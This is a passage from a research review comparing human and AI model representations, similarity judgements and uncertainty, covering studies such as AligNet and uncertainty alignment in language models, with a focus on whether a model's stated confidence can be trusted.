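*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agreement between people and language models. It used 240 sentences that were conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic or in Gen Z slang. Half were altered to remove the relevant feature, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". In the study, 211 students and several language models rated the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning.

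To measure surface agreement, the researchers averaged the ratings within each type of sentence and correlated the model's averages with people's across the 40 questions. To measure structural agreement, they computed the distance between every two sentences from their 40 ratings, then used RSA to compare the model's distances with people's.

A model's average rating can match people's even when the two differ on which items are similar. Suppose people rate three sentences 8, 8 and 2 for sarcasm, and a model rates them 8, 2 and 8. Both averages are 6, but the first sentence is like the second in people's ratings and like the third in the model's.

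The models did the ratings twice, the second time with stricter instructions about the format of their answers. The overall correlations with people were:

| Model | Surface, first prompt | Structure, first prompt | Surface, second prompt | Structure, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
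| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model agreed with people more on the ratings than on the structure. The exception was Llama with the first prompt. Idioms and slang had some of the largest structural gaps. Two random halves of the human sample agreed with each other better than the models agreed with people, so inconsistency among people doesn't fully explain the gaps.

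Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar outputs can arise from different underlying representations. That may be right, but their evidence is indirect, because their "representations" consist of answers to 40 questions and they recorded no internal activity. Part of the gap between output similarity and representation similarity could also come from averaging, which removes noise from the surface scores but not from the distances between individual sentences. They do show that a user who checks whether a model's typical answers look human will tend to overestimate how closely the model matches people in sorting individual cases.

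They also compared three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters and found no consistent improvement with size. The largest did best on sarcasm, but structural agreement on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series. The three models belong to different generations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. All the models in the study are either small or, like GPT-4, several years old.

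### What a high score identifies

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether we can safely infer that the fitted model that best predicts human choices has the most human-like representations. They replaced the people with a model, so they knew the right answer in advance.

1. They took 20 varied image models and fitted a linear map for each one to 4.5 million human judgements from THINGS.
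2. They set each model's temperature so that its simulated choices would be as variable as people's, with a noise ceiling of 67.8 percent.
3. They picked one of these fitted models to stand in for people, and drew random choices from its probabilities on new triplets.
4. They fitted all 20 original models to these synthetic choices from scratch, including the one that had produced them, and tested the predictions on images left out of the fitting.
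5. They counted a success if the model that had produced the choices also predicted them best.

Each of the 20 models served in turn as the stand-in, with 30 random samples of triplets at each of 18 dataset sizes, for a total of 10,800 simulations. Picking a model at random would succeed 5 percent of the time. The method found the right model less than 20 percent of the time with a few thousand triplets, less than half the time with 100,000 (a typical size for a small experiment), and less than 80 percent of the time even with 4.2 million.

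This setting favours the method because the candidates always included the true model. In a real study, the true model is the human mind, which is never one of the candidates.

A version of CLIP was repeatedly the best predictor of data that other models had produced. Four of the 20 models ranked, on average, worse than second at predicting their own data. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, success levelled off at about 70 percent. They then used an easier test, which required only that the best predictor have the same type of training (with labels, without labels, or with images and text) as the model that had produced the data. It did only 73.7 percent of the time.

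### Why flexible fitting hides the differences

Suppose one model represents every image as x and another as Gx, where G is the invertible matrix from the earlier example with the dog and the sofa. If the map W makes the first model fit human choices, then WG⁻¹ makes the second fit them equally well, because G⁻¹ undoes G. After fitting, the two models have the same similarity matrix and make the same predictions. We could not tell them apart by fit alone, however much data we had, even though one may have resembled people before fitting and the other not at all.

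Real models aren't exact linear transformations of one another, but the maps still remove much of the difference between them. These are the odds of matching a human choice for five of the 20 models, in percent:

| Model | No map | Each feature rescaled | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 59.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| VGG-19 | 46.8 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| DINOv2 Large | 41.3 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
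| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9 | 39.9 | 50.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the 20 models shrinks from 17 points to 9. ViT-L/16 is initially six points ahead of CLIP but ends up level with it. DINOv2 is initially well behind VGG-19 but ends up slightly ahead.

A model can predict choices it generated itself less accurately than another model does, because its map has to be learned again from a limited number of noisy choices. For a model with 1,024 features, the map has over a million entries. If the model's similarities were originally far from human ones, the map has to change them a lot and is hard to recover. A model that started closer to human similarities needs less adjustment and can get nearer to the right predictions with the same data. Consistent with this account, Avitan and Golan found that a model was harder to identify the more the original fit to human choices had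 changed its similarities. The CLIP model that repeatedly came out ahead had needed relatively little change. Models whose adjusted representations spread over many dimensions were also harder to identify.

The success rate did not improve when Avitan and Golan cut every model down to 500 features to make all the maps the same size, so having more features wasn't the problem in itself.

Restricting the map makes models easier to tell apart but makes the predictions less accurate. Researchers who choose their method by predictive accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose the one that is least informative about which model is human-like. Avitan and Golan suggest using images on which the models predict different choices, or limiting the maps to ones with some biological justification. Their percentages apply to this task and this set of models, and they expect the problem to get worse with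 larger sets of models.

So how the company got its score matters a lot to the nurse. If its engineers fitted a map first, many models with quite different representations could have got the same score, and there is no evidence that those models would be equally confident in their answers. A high score without a map is harder to get and more informative.

### Different measures, different verdicts

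Even without fitting, the result depends on the measure. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how well several measures group 35 image models by architecture and type of training. They scored each measure by the gap between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of those similarities. RSA scored 3.95 and CKA 3.91, while linear prediction of one model's activity from another's separated the families less well. This agrees with Avitan and Golan's result, which came from a different kind of test. However, a measure that sorts models into families well may not be good at finding the most human-like model, so this doesn't settle which measure to use for comparisons with people.

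A single RSA score can also hide which kinds of similarity are shared. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models with one another. The average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but fell to about 0.10 when they counted only pairs that were close neighbours in at least one of the two models. The models agreed roughly on which topics are far apart, but much less on fine distinctions within a topic.

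Global RSA can be high even when two systems disagree about which items are nearest neighbours. In their example of 20 invented points in five classes, two systems place the classes identically but shuffle the members within each class. Global RSA is 0.93, while the agreement among nearest neighbours is −0.16.

Wu and Khosla compared models only with each other, but the same thing could easily happen when models are compared with people. Three photographs drawn at random from 1,854 kinds of object will rarely show closely similar things, so odd-one-out accuracy mostly reflects coarse distinctions. The nurse's question depends on fine distinctions, such as the difference between two similar drugs with different interactions.

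Noise in the items themselves can distort scores too. Researchers often compare an image model with a language model by giving one a picture and the other a caption of it, but a caption mentions only some of what the picture shows. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions per scene to separate this noise from real disagreement. Under his assumptions, the measured alignment is a product:

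measured CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

Each reliability is a number up to 1 that is higher when a model represents different views or captions of the same scene more consistently. On 5,000 video clips, a small sentence model called MiniLM had a measured alignment of 0.27 with an image model, while Pythia-6.9B, about 300 times larger, had 0.17. MiniLM's text reliability was also higher, at 0.58 to Pythia's 0.35. After correction for reliability, Pythia's alignment was slightly higher, at 0.55 to MiniLM's 0.52. MiniLM had scored higher before the correction because it was less sensitive to wording, and its representation of the scenes was no closer to the image model's.

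Kutlu also found that the models' ranking depended on the measure. The smallest BLOOM language model had by far the lowest corrected CKA of the 16 he tested, at 0.14, but its nearest neighbours overlapped with the image model's about as much as the other models' did.

### What similarity judgements leave out

The THINGS participants weren't asked how sure they were, and a model's similarities determine its confidence only once someone chooses a temperature. The two main studies used different criteria to choose it. In one analysis, Muttenthaler and colleagues chose the temperature that minimised calibration error, so that a model's confidence would agree with how often it matched people. Avitan and Golan chose the temperature that made a model's choices as variable as people's, which aims for human-like confidence regardless of the model's accuracy. These criteria give very different results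 for a weak model. Inception-ResNet-v2, for example, matched people on only 50.7 percent of triplets with new images, even with a full map. If its average confidence on those triplets were the human-like 67.8 percent, it would be overconfident by about 17 points.

Even the calibrated version is calibrated only for predicting which photograph a person will pick as the odd one out. The task has no objectively correct answer, so an answer counts as correct when it matches the participant's choice. A model could predict those choices perfectly and still be badly calibrated on questions whose answers don't depend on what people think, such as whether two drugs are safe together.

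The choices also don't show how unsure any one person is. If half the participants remove the knife and half remove the candelabra, they may all be hesitating, or the two groups may be certain but have different features in mind. The ceiling of two-thirds is the same in both cases.

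## Training models on human judgements

A fitted linear map doesn't change a model's own answers or confidence. To find out whether human-like representations affect confidence, researchers have to change the network itself and see what else changes. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, using AligNet, a method for retraining image models. Lampinen and Greff described this work as a step towards more trustworthy AI.

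### How AligNet works

The THINGS choices cover only one photograph of each object, and models trained on them directly tend to overfit. AligNet therefore uses the human choices to build a teacher model, which then labels as many new triplets as the training needs:

1. A single person's answer to a triplet can't show how divided people would be. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the THINGS choices and used it to estimate the probability that people would pick each image.
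2. They took SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on images and captions, and fitted a linear map to make its probabilities match these estimates. Its odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent. This mapped model is the teacher.
3. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sorted the representations into 500 clusters.
4. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
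5. The teacher gave each triplet a soft label, meaning a probability for each possible choice. For a dog, a wolf and a sofa, a hard label would just be "sofa", but a soft label might be 80 percent sofa, 15 percent wolf and 5 percent dog.
6. They retrained other models, the students, to reproduce the soft labels, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

Training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs is called distillation. The quantity that the student has to minimise for each triplet is

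loss = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

where p_k is the teacher's probability for choice k and q_k is the student's. A student that gave the sofa 98 percent would make the same choice as the teacher, but it would still have a positive loss because it left too little probability for the wolf. So AligNet trains directly for human-like doubt, and any that appears in the students isn't simply a by-product of human-like similarities.

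The students included DINOv1 and DINOv2 (trained on images without labels), CapPa (trained to write captions), a smaller SigLIP, and classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. Retraining reorganised their representations in recognisable ways. For example, one classifier had represented lizards as similar to certain plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background, but after retraining it represented them as similar to other animals.

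### The match improved most on broad distinctions

The researchers tested the students on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out choices they collected from 473 people. Coarse-grained triplets show images from three different categories, fine-grained triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people saw each triplet, and a model scores a point when it picks the majority's choice.

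These are the percentages before and after retraining for the five students of the same standard size. They come from the preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), which has a long supplement:

| Model | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (ViT-B) | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
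| CapPa | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| Human noise ceiling | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

Coarse-grained accuracy rose from 36–57 percent to 66–69 percent, above the noise ceiling. A model that has learned what people typically choose can exceed this ceiling by agreeing with the majority more often than a typical person does.

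The gains on fine-grained triplets were smaller, and DINOv1 didn't gain at all. Muttenthaler and colleagues were surprised to see any improvement on these triplets, since the THINGS judgements mostly concern broad distinctions. These results are less encouraging than the rest of the table for the nurse, whose question depends on a fine distinction between drugs.

Training on pooled judgements also pulls a model towards the average person. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) reports the same problem in models that predict a person's brain activity from the images they see. Fine-tuning on a population's judgements made these models more human-like in general, but capturing how a particular person perceived the images required that person's own similarity judgements.

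But the broad distinctions may be the ones that help people understand a model. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared several kinds of human alignment with how interpretable people found the features inside image models. Agreement with people on high-level categories was associated with interpretability, but agreement on fine visual detail and attention to the same parts of an image were not. Attention had a correlation of only 0.14 with one of the interpretability measures (p = 0.80, which implies that the comparison included very few models). These results give some support to the idea that people can understand a human-like model better, but they concern the model's features, not its confidence.

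### Model uncertainty and human hesitation

Response times can help distinguish people who are hesitant from people who are confident but disagree, because people tend to take longer over a choice when they are unsure. The Levels experiment recorded response times, so Muttenthaler and colleagues could check whether the students were uncertain about the same triplets that people took longer to answer.

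They measured a model's uncertainty by its entropy. Turn the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and then compute

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one choice has all the probability and has a maximum of 1.10 when all three choices are equally likely. In the earlier example with the dog, wolf and sofa, model A's entropy is 0.55 at a temperature of 0.1 and 1.09 at a temperature of 1.

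On coarse-grained triplets, the rank correlation between this entropy and human response time was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining, and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. The correlation also rose on the other two kinds of triplet. The preprint's supplement describes the coarse-grained correlations as close to 0.4, so their exact size is uncertain, but the increase is large either way. This result comes closest, of those on AligNet, to showing that human-like representations lead to human-like confidence.

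This result doesn't show whether a stated certainty like the nurse's 90 percent can be trusted. These models don't output a stated certainty. The entropy measures how evenly matched three similarities are, and someone has to compute it from outside the model. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the level of uncertainty. If we halved every entropy, the model would look much more certain, but its correlation with response times would be the same. So the correlation could be high even in a badly overconfident model.

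Response time is also an imperfect stand-in for doubt. The median was 2.0 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.1 for fine-grained ones and 3.3 for coarse-grained ones, which fits the idea that harder choices take longer. But within each kind of triplet, response time correlated only 0.33 to 0.44 with how much people disagreed. Participants were not asked how sure they were, and someone may be slow because a photograph is unclear or there are many features to compare, yet still feel certain of the final choice.

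Because the triplets have no objectively right answer, we can check whether a model is uncertain about the same ones people are, but not whether the uncertainty of either is justified.

### Gains in accuracy

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested the students on tasks that have right answers. They froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier on its representations, before and after AligNet.

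In one-shot learning, the classifier gets a single labelled example of each category. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and increased DINOv2's accuracy at recognising pet breeds 2.7-fold. The BREEDS tests use images that differ systematically from the training images, which is called distribution shift. For instance, the classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles as dogs. With AligNet, all the models improved on all four tests.

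ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that image models tend to get wrong but people find easier. Every model improved on it, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The average gains were under two points on corrupted images and artistic renditions, and the SigLIP models got slightly worse. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained little or nothing on tests of this kind, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

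The models became more reliable in the sense that they make fewer mistakes when conditions change. These gains are also the best evidence that sharing human concepts helps a model on unfamiliar cases. But a user can't tell from them when to believe the model. After AligNet, the standard classifier was still right on only 15 percent of ImageNet-A images, and SigLIP on 37 percent. With so many errors left, it matters whether the model's confidence is low on the images it gets wrong.

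Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's stated certainty is more trustworthy. Suppose a model is right on 10 percent of a set of hard images, with an average confidence of 60 percent. If retraining raises its accuracy to 15 percent and its average confidence to 70 percent, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 50 to 55 percentage points.

### How much comes from the human judgements

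AligNet gives each student 10 million extra training examples labelled by a strong teacher, which might help even if the labels had nothing to do with people. To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that they had not fitted to human choices. They also tried fitting a linear map to each student without any retraining. Here are the coarse-grained accuracies on Levels, in percent:

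| Model | Original | Retrained, ordinary teacher | Linear map only | Full AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (ViT-B) | 36.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 |

For the classifier, about 20 of the 32 points came from copying a better model, without human judgements. For DINOv2, copying the ordinary teacher made the match with people worse, but adding human judgements made it better than before training. CapPa and SigLIP already contained the relevant information, since a linear map alone brought them about as close to people as full retraining did.

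The same comparison strengthens the response-time result. Retraining with the ordinary teacher raised the correlation for some students and lowered it for DINOv2, but the full method gave a significantly higher correlation for every model and every kind of triplet. So the human judgements contributed to the human-like uncertainty. It's less clear how much of this came from matching people's choices and how much from the estimates of human doubt in the soft labels. A linear map fitted to those estimates predicted response times as well as or better than an earlier kind fitted only to the choices, which suggests that the choices contributed part of the effect.

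The accuracy gains depend less on human judgements, since most of the improvement in one-shot learning remained with an ordinary teacher that had not been fitted to them. The human-fitted teacher did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage. Random triplets gave much worse results than triplets drawn from clusters.

Training student models directly on the THINGS choices nearly always reduced their one-shot accuracy on ImageNet. A developer who trains a model directly on human judgements could therefore make it less accurate.

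One piece of evidence supports the other side. On BREEDS, even the teacher improved when the researchers retrained it on its own labels, and some students overtook it on one of the tests. Muttenthaler and colleagues think this suggests that the human part of the data matters more for distribution shift than the teacher's other knowledge.

### An earlier theory: a U-shaped relation

Before AligNet, the evidence on whether alignment helps was mixed. According to the 2023 survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, models that are better at recognising objects often agree less with human judgements. As a possible explanation, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argued in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* that models should learn well from few examples if their alignment with people is high or very low, and worst if it is in between.

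Suppose Alice wants to teach Bob where a new object belongs, and can only answer questions such as "is it closer to the wolf than to the sofa?" Let ε be the share of such questions on which Bob's representations imply the opposite answer to Alice's. In information theory, this is a channel that flips each bit with probability ε, and the useful information per answer is

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

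The number of answers Bob needs is proportional to at least 1/C:

| Share of answers reversed (ε) | Information per answer (C) | Answers needed, compared with ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 8.4 times |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table is symmetrical because if Bob knows that 90 percent of the answers are reversed for him, he can flip them all and be right 90 percent of the time. If half are reversed, he can do no better than guess.

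Sucholutsky and Griffiths used more than 425,000 human similarity judgements to measure the alignment of 491 image models. The best-aligned models learned new categories from few examples much better than the others, and the worst-aligned models tended to beat those in the middle. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet-A, a set of harder images. By one measure of alignment, the five best-aligned models averaged 60 percent on it, the five worst-aligned 31 percent, and the five closest to average alignment 10 percent. A model's squared distance from average alignment accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in one-shot learning.

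The data fit the theory less closely than they appear to. The theory predicts the low point of the U where half of the answers are reversed, but the statistical test placed it at the models' average alignment, which may be a different point. The BEiT models all had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so their design could explain part of the left side of the U. The models being compared also differ in many other ways. AligNet is a better test of the effect of raising alignment because it compares each model with itself.

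Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the results of the students that got worse after direct training on THINGS to overfitting to a small set of photographs. This is a simpler explanation than the U-shaped pattern, which would require that more alignment had moved the students into the bad middle range.

Later evidence supports the claim that a model can be robust without being human-like. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined 17 image classifiers ranked among the best at resisting adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. The more robust classifiers did not agree better with people. On one agreement score, they ranged from 0.28 to 0.52, while the human noise ceiling was between 0.74 and 0.79.

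Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found that alignment measured on everyday objects predicted learning less well for pictures of clothing, and even less well for handwritten digits. They name drug design among the fields where human representations may not help at all and a model should match the underlying physical laws instead. Predicting drug interactions could well be similar. The company's score for aspirin, ibuprofen and bicycles might then be a poor guide to how well its model handles the nurse's question.

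### Alignment and calibration

Neither the AligNet article nor the preprint and its supplement reports a measure of calibration. Yet Muttenthaler and colleagues begin the article by observing that AI systems are often overconfident whereas people tend to be well calibrated, and they suggest that the way models organise concepts probably contributes to weaknesses like this one. They test the suggestion for generalisation and robustness, but not for overconfidence. By "well calibrated" they mean that people's uncertainty tends to correlate with their inaccuracy, which is closer to what this report calls discrimination.

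The missing experiment would be fairly easy, since the retrained models are public. One could train the same kind of classifier on each model's representations before and after AligNet, then compare ECE and AUROC on new images, including some from BREEDS and ImageNet-A. A comparison with the version retrained with the ordinary teacher would show whether any change came from the human judgements. The result would still depend partly on the classifier, which can be overconfident whatever representation it uses.

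Studies that measure calibration before and after this kind of training are hard to find. Recent experiments tend to measure human-likeness instead. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of one network, varying only the balance between learning to label images and learning what images look like. On each of six tests, including how well a model's probabilities matched the spread of human answers, the most human-like version had a mixture of the two. This shows that a developer can make a model's uncertainty more human-like without training it on human similarity judgements. But the probabilities were scored by their match to human answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the more human-like versions had better calibrated confidence.

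The closest thing to a comparison across many models uses behaviour instead of representations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration error and shape bias in 326 image classifiers. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its texture suggests something else. People rely heavily on shape, so a high shape bias is human-like.

The relationship between shape bias and calibration depended on the kind of training. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to make the model misclassify them, increased shape bias and tended to make calibration worse. Models that learned from unlabelled images, with only a final layer trained on labels, had more shape bias and better calibration than ordinary classifiers.

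## Whether people and models are unsure about the same things

If a model's confidence rests on considerations similar to a person's, as step 2 of the argument claims, the model should tend to be unsure about the same questions as people. AligNet's retrained image models passed a version of this test, since their uncertainty rose and fell with human response times. Other researchers have tested models that weren't trained to match human uncertainty. They measure uncertainty alignment, which is the item-by-item correlation between human and model uncertainty.

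It isn't obvious that a user should want this correlation to be high. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) give a reason on each side in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. Users can apply what they know about hesitant colleagues to a model whose doubt resembles people's, but a person and a model with different doubts can compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, a nurse who already hesitates over rare drug combinations learns little from a model that is unsure about the same ones, and would learn much more from a model that was unsure about a combination nurses wrongly believe to be safe.

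### Thirty language models and four sets of questions

Moore and colleagues tested 30 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models are small, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and date from 2023 or 2024. They come from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families. Half are base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other half are instruction-tuned versions of the same models, trained further to follow requests and hold conversations.

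| Question set | Questions | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Coane | 421 on general knowledge | older adults' answers and response times |
| CamChoice | 504 on reading comprehension | share of people choosing each answer |
| ProtoQA | 8,724 with no right answer, such as what might protect you from the sun at the beach | share of people giving each answer |
| MMLU | more than 14,000 on factual subjects | none, so used only for calibration |

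The first measure of human uncertainty was disagreement. The researchers took the entropy of the shares of people choosing each answer and divided it by its maximum, giving a normalised entropy that runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when people split evenly. With four options, a split of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent gives 0.68. The second measure, available only for Coane, was average response time, which the researchers treat as a sign of how unsure individuals were.

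The 17 measures of model uncertainty all come from the token probabilities at the point where the model gives its answer, and none is a confidence the model stated. One is the entropy over the answer letters, and another is the entropy over the ten most probable tokens of any kind.

### What they found

The match between people's and models' uncertainty was weak to moderate on multiple-choice questions. It was clearest on Coane when human uncertainty was measured by how much people disagreed. On CamChoice it appeared for some models and measures but not others, and on ProtoQA it was consistent but very weak. Larger models answered more of the factual questions correctly, but their uncertainty was no closer to people's.

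The Coane questions also exist in an open version, in which people and models answer without seeing any options. On this version, models showed almost no uncertainty alignment with people. Only one model, Falcon 3 10B, showed a significant correlation, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the extra text the model had generated after its answer.

Part of this drop comes from the human data rather than the change of format. For the open version, the researchers had only response times to compare with the models' uncertainty, and response times matched it less consistently on multiple choice too.

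However, the models' uncertainty on the open questions was well calibrated and predicted their own errors fairly well, but it had almost no relation to how long people took to answer. A user could have relied on it even though it wasn't human-like by this measure. This is evidence that accurate confidence doesn't require human-like doubt.

On the multiple-choice version of Coane, instruction-tuned models were less aligned with human uncertainty than their base versions by nearly every measure, and less well calibrated by many. One measure, the probability of the chosen letter, was well calibrated for most models but badly misleading for the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Tuning did not generally improve accuracy. On the open questions, some measures became better calibrated after tuning.

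Alignment and calibration fell together, but this doesn't show that one depends on the other. Instruction tuning changes token probabilities in many ways at once and could easily damage each separately. The result still matters for the nurse, because the chatbots people use are instruction-tuned.

### The signal inside the models

Moore and colleagues also trained a probe on each layer of the models to predict human uncertainty on the Coane multiple-choice questions. The probes did better than measures based on token probabilities. For one Gemma model, the best probe's predictions correlated with human disagreement at about 0.6, compared with 0.32 for the best of those measures. The signal for disagreement tended to grow stronger in later layers, while the signal for response time stayed fairly flat. This suggests that the models contain more information about how much a group will disagree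 than about how long individuals will take to answer.

Comparing 0.6 with 0.32 is somewhat unfair to the token probabilities, because the researchers fitted the probe to human data but used the token probabilities as they were. The two figures also seem to be different kinds of correlation. As with the fitted linear maps for similarity judgements, the probe shows that information about human doubt is available in the model, not that the model uses it. The probe could succeed by detecting a question's topic, if people disagree more about some topics than others. It was also fitted to predict human uncertainty rather than the model's own accuracy, so it would be useful to the nurse only if the model failed on the questions that divide people.

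### Similar doubts with different opinions

Two earlier studies by the same group used opinion surveys, whose questions have no correct answers. In *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) chose 38 such questions so that differences in knowledge between people and models couldn't affect the comparison. They argue that calibration may be the wrong goal for a model meant to behave like a person, because people can be completely certain whether or not they are right.

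*Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) extended the comparison to 2,998 survey questions and ten models. Several entropy measures correlated with human disagreement at 0.5 or more for every model. But the models chose the most popular human answer only 27 to 43 percent of the time, compared with about 26.5 percent by chance. The models' rankings of all the options by probability were about as far from people's rankings as random ones would be.

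The models seemed to be less certain on questions that divided people, even though their answers didn't match people's views. If that is right, a model can be unsure about the same questions as people for different reasons, so a high correlation between human and model uncertainty is weak evidence for step 2.

The number of options per question may also help explain why the two studies got different results. An even split between two options has an entropy of 0.69, and an even split among five has an entropy of 1.61. If people and models both spread their answers over however many options a question lists, their entropies will correlate even if they agree about nothing. The formula in the 2025 paper doesn't correct for this, while the 2026 study divided human entropy by its maximum and found only very weak alignment on ProtoQA, which also asks for preferences. The studies also used different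 questions and mostly different models, so this may be only part of the reason.

### Stated confidence in newer models

The nurse sees a stated confidence, not a token probability. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) compared human uncertainty with the stated confidence of three small commercial models. The models read a student's conversation with an AI tutor about a maths problem and judged whether the student had shown a particular piece of understanding. Three experts had independently made each of 2,100 such judgements, agreeing unanimously on 1,887 and splitting two to one on 213.

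An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of the experts. The table shows each model's average confidence, its correlation with the experts' response times, and its AUROC, the measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Confidence, experts unanimous | Confidence, experts split | Correlation with response time | AUROC, experts unanimous | AUROC, experts split |
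|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 83% | −0.43 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82% | 77% | −0.27 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99% | 98% | −0.18 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

All three models were less confident where the experts disagreed or took longer. The more closely a model's confidence followed difficulty for humans, the better it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. This is the most favourable result so far for the idea that human-like doubt and accurate doubt go together.

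The comparison still covers only three models, and Gemini did poorly on both counts because it used just three different confidence values across all 2,100 judgements, too few to follow anything closely. Burleigh also counted an answer as right if it agreed with most experts, which ties the two properties together. A model that can tell when experts will disagree can then also tell, to some extent, when it is likely to be marked wrong. No such link exists for the nurse's question, because whether two drugs are safe together doesn't depend on how many experts agree.

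On the split judgements, confidence was much less useful for picking out errors. Gemini's was no better than chance, and Claude's was not much better. Some of those "errors" may have been correct, since one expert in three agreed with them. Even so, this matters to a user who wants help with hard cases, because a model's confidence can be lower on the right group of cases and still be a poor guide to which answers within that group are wrong.

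Burleigh is cautious about explaining the correlation. Long conversations, for example, might lower a model's confidence and take people longer to read, even if the model and the experts are not responding to the same ambiguity.

### Are models better calibrated than people?

Moore and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models tend to be better calibrated than people. On Coane, every model had a calibration error of about 0.1 or less by at least one measure. People's error on multiple choice was 0.226 when uncertainty was measured by disagreement and 0.210 when it was measured by response time. Their error on the open questions was 0.445.

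These figures aren't comparable, because they come from different formulas. For the models, the researchers used a version of ECE, which compares averages within bins. For people, they took the gap on each question separately and then averaged the gaps:

human error = (1/|Q|) Σ |Acc(q) − Conf(q)|

Here Q is the set of questions, Acc(q) is the share of people who answered question q correctly, and Conf(q) is the group's confidence on it.

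Averaging the gaps question by question never gives a smaller error than binning and usually gives a larger one. Suppose people's confidence is 70 percent on each of two questions, but 90 percent get the first right and 50 percent get the second right. The gap is 0.20 on each question, so the human formula gives an error of 0.20. If both questions fall in a single bin, average confidence and average accuracy are both 70 percent, so the model formula gives an error of zero.

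Applying the human formula to a model shows how large the effect can be. Take a perfectly calibrated model that is 70 percent confident in every answer. On the 70 percent of questions it gets right, the gap is 0.30, and on the rest it is 0.70. The average is 0.42, about twice the human figure for multiple choice. (This isn't a fair comparison either, because a model's single answer is simply right or wrong, whereas the human accuracy on each question is an average over many people.)

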